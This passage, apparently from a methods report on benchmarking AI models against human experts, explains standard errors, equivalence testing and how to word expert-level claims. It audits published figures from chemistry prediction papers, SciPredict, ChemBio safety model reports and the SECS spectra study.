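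Even for raters, the rule about accuracy may not always hold. On the chatbot conversations, the 2025 simulations gave the best results for accuracy with one rater per item. Later work by Pandita and colleagues, which resampled real ratings instead of generating artificial ones, gave the best results with 40 raters per item. Matching the design to the measure still seems sound, but a pilot study with a few experts is a better guide to the right numbers than either set of simulations.

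### Repeated model runs

Many models give different answers when run twice on the same question, so researchers often run them several times and average the scores. This reduces the uncertainty from variation between runs, but not from the choice of items.

Suppose a model always gets 48 of 80 items right, always misses 16, and gets each of the other 16 right half the time. Its average score is 70%. The score has a standard deviation of 2.5 points between runs, so the average of ten runs has a standard error of 0.8 points over runs and could accurately be reported as 70.0 ± 0.8. But that figure leaves out the variation from choosing a different set of 80 items. With that included, the standard error is about 4.5 points for the average of ten runs, only slightly less than the 5.1 points for a single run.

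Running a model ten times on 80 items does not produce 800 independent tests, and neither does giving the same 80 reactions to ten chemists. Repeated runs are still useful when the test is short or the model's answers vary a lot. They also show how reliable the model is, which a user who will ask only once needs to know.

Running one trained model several times doesn't show how much results would vary if the model were trained again. The interval has to include that variation when the claim is about a training method, but not when it is about a commercial model that people can use as it is.

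### What a plus-or-minus figure may mean

The same ten scores can produce three different plus-or-minus figures:

| Printed result | Figure after the ± | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| 48.2 ± 17.4 | Standard deviation | How much the chemists' scores differ from one another |
| 48.2 ± 5.5 | Standard error | How far the mean would typically move with another ten chemists |
| 48.2 ± 12.4 | Half the width of the 95% interval | A range for the mean of all such chemists |

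Readers who mistake the standard error for a 95% interval will think the result is more than twice as precise as it is, and the error is worse with a tiny panel. The spectra study by Alberts and colleagues reports a spread of 5.10 points for its three students, but the 95% interval for students in general is about 16 points either way.

Standard errors in the same table can measure different kinds of variation. Liu and colleagues report them for both models and biologists on laboratory tasks. On fragment design, GPT-5.4 scored 0.91 ± 0.02 and the biologists scored 0.33 ± 0.12. The model's standard error reflects variation over ten runs of the same model, while the biologists' reflects variation between twelve people. Multiplying 0.12 by the t value for twelve people gives a rough 95% interval of 0.07 to 0.59 for the biologists. The paper's chart of the same results shows 95% bootstrap intervals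 for the models instead of standard errors. Neither the table nor the chart measures how the results would change with other biology tasks.

A standard error of zero also doesn't rule out a fairly high failure rate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 1.00 ± 0.00 on programming the laboratory robot because all ten of its runs earned full marks. But a model with a 25% chance of failing each run would still succeed ten times in a row about 6% of the time.

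To prevent misreadings, a table's caption can state whether an uncertainty figure is a standard deviation, a standard error or an interval, and whether it reflects variation across people, items, runs or trained copies of the model. For example, "Standard error over 10 chemists, all answering the same 80 reactions" shows readers that the figure excludes uncertainty from the choice of reactions.

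## Wording and reporting an expert-level claim

Most readers learn a human baseline's result from one sentence in an abstract or a press release. Jin and colleagues described their result on the 80 reactions in four ways. In the abstract, their model "rivals the performance of domain experts". In the introduction, it "outperforms domain experts by a large margin". In the results section, it is "very close to the best individual performer", and in the appendix, it "performs at the expert chemist level".

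Each wording fits a comparison in the paper. The model led the panel's mean by 21 points, which is a large margin, and it was within three points of the best chemist. But someone who reads only the abstract or only the introduction can't tell which comparison its wording describes.

### What each wording needs

An *expert-level claim* is any statement that a model matches, rivals or exceeds trained people on a task. Four common wordings of this claim need quite different evidence.

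| Wording | Evidence it needs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "Above the panel's average" | A higher score than the panel's mean on the same items | Whether other experts or other items would give the same result |
| "Within the range of the panel" | A score between the lowest and highest members' scores | Nearly everything, if the panel is varied |
| "On par with experts" | An interval for the difference that fits inside a margin stated in advance | Whether the model and the experts get the same items right |
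| "Better than experts" | An interval for the lead over the average expert that lies above zero and allows for the choice of both experts and items | How many individual experts still beat the model |

"Within the range" is the weakest claim. A model that scored 20% would have been within the range of the 2017 panel, although nine of the ten people did better. Adding people to a panel can widen the range but never narrow it. A rank, such as "scored higher than four of the six chemists", is just as short and much more informative.

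Many readers will take "better than experts" to mean better than any expert. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was far better than the average biologist at designing DNA fragments but worse than five of the twelve, and a fair description would include both facts.

Verb tense matters because changing "outperformed these ten chemists" to "outperforms chemists" turns a reported result into a prediction about chemists who weren't tested. Words such as "rivals" and "human-level" have no agreed meaning, so anyone who uses them should name the comparison in the same sentence.

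### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "equal"

Researchers sometimes write "on par" because a statistical test found no significant difference. A test with few enough items will almost never find one, so this standard makes parity easier to claim with less data. For example, if a model and a chemist each answer the same five questions about reactions, the paired test from the previous section can't give a p-value below 0.06, even if the model gets all five right and the chemist gets none.

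An *equivalence test* reverses the burden of proof. Researchers first state the largest difference they would consider unimportant, called the margin (δ). They claim equivalence only if the data rule out a larger difference in either direction. If d is the model's lead and SE is its standard error, both of these have to hold:

$$-\delta < d - 1.645\,SE \qquad\text{and}\qquad d + 1.645\,SE < \delta$$

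The 90% interval for the lead has to fit inside the margin. The interval is 90% instead of the usual 95% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level.

In the paired example from the previous section, the model led one expert by 7.5 points with a standard error of 6.8, so the 90% interval runs from −3.7 to 18.7. The lower end is within the ten-point equivalence margin, but the upper end is outside it. The ordinary test for a difference was not significant (p = 0.36). The data therefore show neither that the two differ nor that they are equivalent, so the accurate wording is that the test was too small to tell.

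Even a tie would not have shown that the model and the expert were equivalent within ten points. If the 30 items that only one of them got right had split 15 to 15, the interval would have extended 11.3 points either side of zero. At that rate of disagreement, a test needs about 320 items for an 80% chance of showing equivalence, assuming the two really are equal.

A claim about experts in general needs even more data. Under the previous section's assumptions, the model's lead over a panel of ten experts has a standard error of 5.5 points on 80 items. If the model were exactly as good as the average expert, a study of this size would have only about a one-in-seven chance of showing equivalence within ten points. Twenty experts and 230 items would raise that chance to about 80%.

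The margin should depend on how people will use the predictions. For a laboratory that acts on 200 predictions a year, a ten-point difference means 20 more wrong ones. If each wastes two days of work, a ten-point margin is probably too wide. Researchers also have to set the margin before they see the results. In the example above, someone who chose it afterwards could pick 20 points and report that the model was on par with the expert.

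A laboratory often needs to know only that a model isn't much worse than its chemists. Statisticians call this claim non-inferiority, and it depends only on the lower limit. The example does support the claim that the model is no more than ten points worse than this expert on items of this kind.

### Auditing the published figures

Simple arithmetic can reveal some errors in published scores. For example, on a test of 80 items with half points allowed, every percentage score must be a multiple of 0.625.

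| Published score | Whose score | Nearest possible scores |
|---|---|---|
| 69.1% | The 2017 model | 68.8% and 69.4% |
| 72.0% | One chemist, in the 2017 paper's main text | 71.9% and 72.5% |
| 72.5% | The 2018 graph model | 72.5% (58 of 80) |
| 76.5% | The best participant in the second study | 76.3% and 76.9% |
| 87.5% | The Molecular Transformer | 87.5% (70 of 80) |

Three of the five are impossible as the score of one person, or one run of a model, on all 80 items.

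The 72.0% in the table is probably a mistake for the appendix's 40.0%, which fits the published mean. Jin and colleagues repeat the 72.0% in the text as the best chemist's score, and the error made the model look worse.

The model's 69.1% may also reflect help that the chemists probably lacked. Schwaller and colleagues list two scores for the 2017 model on the full test set: 79.6% when the input separated the reagents from the reactants, and 74% when it didn't. Jin and colleagues don't say which kind of input the model had for the 80 reactions. If the reagents were separated, that may account for some of the model's 21-point lead.

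The 76.5% comes from Schwaller and colleagues, who call it "the average of the best human". The best participant may have skipped one question. If they got 2 of the other 9 in that rarity group right and 59 of the 70 in the other groups, the average of the eight group percentages would be 76.5%. The supplement by Coley and colleagues doesn't mention skipped questions, however, and Schwaller and colleagues may instead have read the figure off a chart. The discrepancy amounts to less than one reaction, which is too small to erase the Molecular Transformer's lead.

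The same paper gives the number of participants as twelve, while Coley and colleagues give eleven. This is probably a slip, but anyone citing a human baseline should take the numbers from the original study.

A figure can also mislead even when it is arithmetically possible. In their introduction, Jin and colleagues report accuracies of 83.9% and 77.9% on two datasets. Their results table gives 83.9% as the model's score when the researchers added the right product to its list of candidates if it was missing. Without this addition, the model scored 79.6%. The 77.9% figure doesn't appear in the table.

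### Parity and significance in the later papers

In their abstract, Coley and colleagues write that their model "performs on par with expert chemists with years of formal training". Only in the body of the article do they warn that this was a small qualitative comparison, and in the supplement they add that a rigorous comparison would need a larger and more tightly controlled study. These warnings are fair, but the abstract should have reflected them, because it is all that most people read.

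The data can't support "on par" by an equivalence test, at least against the best participant, who got about 61 of the 80 reactions right to the model's 58. Showing equivalence within ten points would require that only one of them was right on at most nine reactions. If their mistakes were unrelated, we would expect about 31 such reactions. Something like "scored four points below the best of eleven participants" would have been accurate, and still impressive in 2018.

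Schwaller and colleagues describe their model's score as "significantly higher" than the best human's and the graph model's, but they report no significance test. Whether the lead over the best human would pass one depends on which reactions the chemist missed, as the previous section showed. It would have been safer to describe that lead as "eleven points higher".

Their abstract also describes the model's confidence score as "89% accurate" at classifying whether a prediction is correct. That figure is an area under the ROC curve of 0.89, which means that a randomly chosen correct prediction has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen incorrect one 89% of the time. This is a useful result, but it isn't an accuracy. On a test where the model is right 88.6% of the time, a program that labelled every prediction "correct" would be 88.6% accurate but wouldn't help a chemist decide which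 predictions to trust.

### When equal accuracy is not equally useful

A model and an expert can be equally accurate but differ in how well their confidence predicts which of their answers are correct. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 405 prediction tasks based on experiments from papers published after March 2025. About half the experiments were in biology and a quarter each in physics and chemistry. Building the benchmark took 7,380 hours of expert time and cost $336,000.

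Each task consists of a description of an experiment and a question about its result. About 40% of the tasks are multiple choice, 32% need a written answer and 28% need a number within an accepted range. Fifteen language models answered without web access. A separate group of experts, three-quarters of them with doctorates, answered questions matched to their specialties.

The models scored between 14% and 26%. The experts scored about 20% overall, with 26.00% in physics, 23.15% in biology and 8.82% in chemistry. These percentages exactly match 26 correct answers out of 100, 47 out of 203 and 9 out of 102, or 82 out of 405 in total. The human figure therefore seems to come from one expert answer per task, and its standard error from the choice of tasks alone is about two points.

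Sehwag and colleagues write that some models exceed human performance. The best model leads by about six points, which is only around two standard errors if the two scores are treated as independent. Being the best of fifteen models also involves some luck, as does being the best member of a panel. "Roughly on par" seems a better description, but a ten-point margin would be far too wide to support it. Someone who guessed on the multiple-choice tasks and got everything else wrong would score 10% to 13%, which could also count as "on par with experts" under that margin.

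Experts and models differed more in judging which outcomes were predictable. Both rated each task from 1 (impossible to answer without running the experiment) to 5 (very feasible). The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on tasks they rated 1 to about 80% on those they rated 5. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever rating they gave.

Suppose a laboratory has 100 possible experiments and wants to skip those whose results it can predict. An expert marks 20 as predictable and gets 16 of them right, along with 4 of the other 80. A model also marks 20 and gets 20 right overall, but its marks are unrelated to whether its predictions are right, so only about 4 of the 20 it marks are right. Both have an accuracy of 20%. The laboratory could reasonably skip the experiments the expert marked, but if it skipped the ones the model marked, it would be relying on about 16 wrong predictions.

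The models were more accurate on the tasks that the experts had rated as predictable, but the models couldn't identify those tasks. This suggests that a laboratory might do well to have people choose the questions and use the model for some of the answers.

Question format may explain part of the rise in the experts' accuracy. Models did best on multiple-choice questions and worst on numerical ones, and if the experts did too, they may have rated the multiple-choice tasks as more predictable. But format can't explain the whole rise, because even if all 82 correct expert answers were on multiple-choice tasks, the experts would have been right on only about half of those tasks, well short of 80%.

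The result will also go out of date. Newer models have replaced the ones in the study, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and models trained later may have seen the papers behind the tasks. Sehwag and colleagues asked the models to state their confidence rather than using the probabilities that models compute internally. The Molecular Transformer's confidence score uses such probabilities and separates right answers from wrong ones fairly well, so unreliable confidence estimates aren't a general property of prediction models.

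A human baseline without confidence ratings can support a claim about accuracy but not about usefulness. Asking each expert for a rating adds a few seconds per item.

### Human baselines in safety reports

Most leading AI companies publish a report with each major model that includes tests of whether the model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Developers often use expert performance as a threshold in these tests. A model that scores clearly below experts on an easy test of relevant knowledge probably couldn't provide that help, but one that beats them needs further testing, because answering questions well is far from enough to show that it could.

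In ordinary research, comparing a model with the best expert makes an expert-level claim more cautious. In a safety test, it makes the conclusion less cautious, because a high human score makes a capable model look safely below the threshold. A weak panel produces false alarms instead. Developers can conclude that a model falls short of experts only if the whole interval for the difference (model minus expert) lies below zero, not merely if the model scores slightly lower.

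The STREAM standard by McCaslin and colleagues sets out what developers should report about such tests. It has 28 criteria and draws on advice from 23 experts in government, companies and research. For a human baseline, it asks for:

- the number of participants, their qualifications and how the developer recruited them, including anything likely to bias the sample
- their scores, with a measure of uncertainty and a reason for the choice of summary figure
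- any important differences between the test the humans took and the one the model took
- how the developer elicited the human performance

A developer that has no human baseline should explain why and offer another comparison. The information has to be in the model report, even if another group ran the baseline. McCaslin and colleagues also ask developers to state which scores would indicate that a dangerous ability is present or absent, and whether they chose those thresholds before the test. The standard covers only the quality of reporting, so a badly designed test can meet every criterion if the developer describes it fully.

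*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies the STREAM standard to the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which predate STREAM.

| Model report | Most criteria at least partly met for any one test | Virology Capabilities Test: expert score given? | Virology Capabilities Test: confidence interval labelled? |
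|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 11 of 20 | Yes | No |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 | Yes | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 | No | Yes |

For this virology test, no report gave both an expert score and an interval for the model's score, both of which a careful comparison needs. Across all the tests, 16 of the 23 criteria were each met, fully or in part, by at least one report. No report met the other seven, which included providing example questions and stating clearly what evidence would have changed the conclusion. All three assessors had helped write STREAM, so they were judging the reports by their own standard, but they sent their assessments to the companies for comment.

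Reed and colleagues then added published expert scores to Gemini 2.5 Pro's results. The model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. Google DeepMind's report had compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not how close it was to expert level.

Reed and colleagues point out that the added comparison is also flawed, because the experts had to find every correct option on the virology test, while the model had to pick only one. The format can change scores a lot, so a human score on one version is a poor baseline for a model's score on the other. On the easier version, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%, but on the harder one, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

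### Rewording the SECS claim

In *End-to-end multimodal structure elucidation from raw spectra*, Mirza, Patiny and Jablonka (2026) present SECS, a system that works out a molecule's structure from its spectra. They write in the abstract that it "matches expert chemist performance in head-to-head comparisons in a pilot study". In the University of Jena's press release, *Artificial intelligence evaluates chemical spectra in minutes*, Körner reports that chemists tried 20 difficult problems and that SECS performed comparably to "the participating specialists". A heading in the release calls them "experienced specialists".

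If this is the contest in the developer's post mentioned earlier, only three of the six people were NMR experts, so "experienced specialists" describes half of the panel. Beating one expert out of three places SECS within the experts' range, which is a weaker claim than matching them.

Twenty molecules are also far too few to show that two predictors match. Suppose SECS and an expert tied, and each solved four molecules that the other missed. The 90% interval for the difference would extend 23 percentage points either side of zero. Mirza and colleagues were right to include the words "in a pilot study", which hint at this limitation. Körner also includes them, but gives neither the size of the panel nor any scores from the contest. The release also mentions a success rate of more than 80%, but that figure comes from a separate benchmark, not the 20 problems.

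A better sentence would be: "In a pilot study with 20 molecules, SECS scored higher than one of three NMR experts; the study was too small to show whether SECS is as accurate as experts in general." This claim is weaker, but it would remain true whatever a larger study found.

### A reporting list, filled in for the 2017 study

The left column can serve as a checklist for any human baseline. The right column gives the entries for the study by Jin and colleagues.

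| What to report | The 2017 study |
|---|---|
| Main human figure, and when the researchers chose it | Mean of ten people; time of choice not reported |
| Items and how the researchers drew them | 80 patent reactions, ten at random from each of eight groups by template popularity |
| Check of the recorded answers | None reported for the 80 items |
| Possible leakage | Training reactions may come from the same patents |
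| Panel | Eight people experienced in organic chemistry and two chemical engineering students, apparently all at MIT |
| Conditions for the panel | Given the reactants; time, tools and pay not reported |
| Conditions for the model | Not clear whether the input separated the reagents |
| Scoring rule | Exact match; half points for near misses only in an additional analysis, by an undefined rule |
| Every individual score | Reported, but one differs between the main text and the appendix |
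| Uncertainty | None reported; the intervals below are later estimates |
| Equivalence margin, if the claim is parity | None |
| Confidence ratings | None reported |
| Exclusions and skipped items | None reported |
| Individual answers, for paired comparisons | Not in the paper |

Coley and colleagues published all 80 questions and the recorded answers with the preprint of their article, so others can test a new model or a new panel on the same items. However, a language model may since have been trained on them.

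The statement below uses the appendix scores and the wider of the standard errors estimated in the previous section.

> On 80 reactions from US patents, ten from each of eight groups ranging from common to rare, the model named the recorded product for 69.1%. Ten participants, most or all of them at MIT, averaged 48.2%, with scores from 16.3% to 66.3%. Only exact matches counted. The model's lead over the average participant was 21 points (95% interval roughly 4 to 37, allowing for the choice of both people and reactions). Its lead over the average of the eight participants with experience in organic chemistry was 14 points (roughly 0 to 28). The model scored about three points higher than the best participant, which is too little to show that it is more accurate than that person. These results don't estimate accuracy on an ordinary mix of patent reactions, and they don't compare the model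 with specialists working in their own fields. No number of correct answers out of 80 gives 69.1%, so the model's score needs checking against the original answers.
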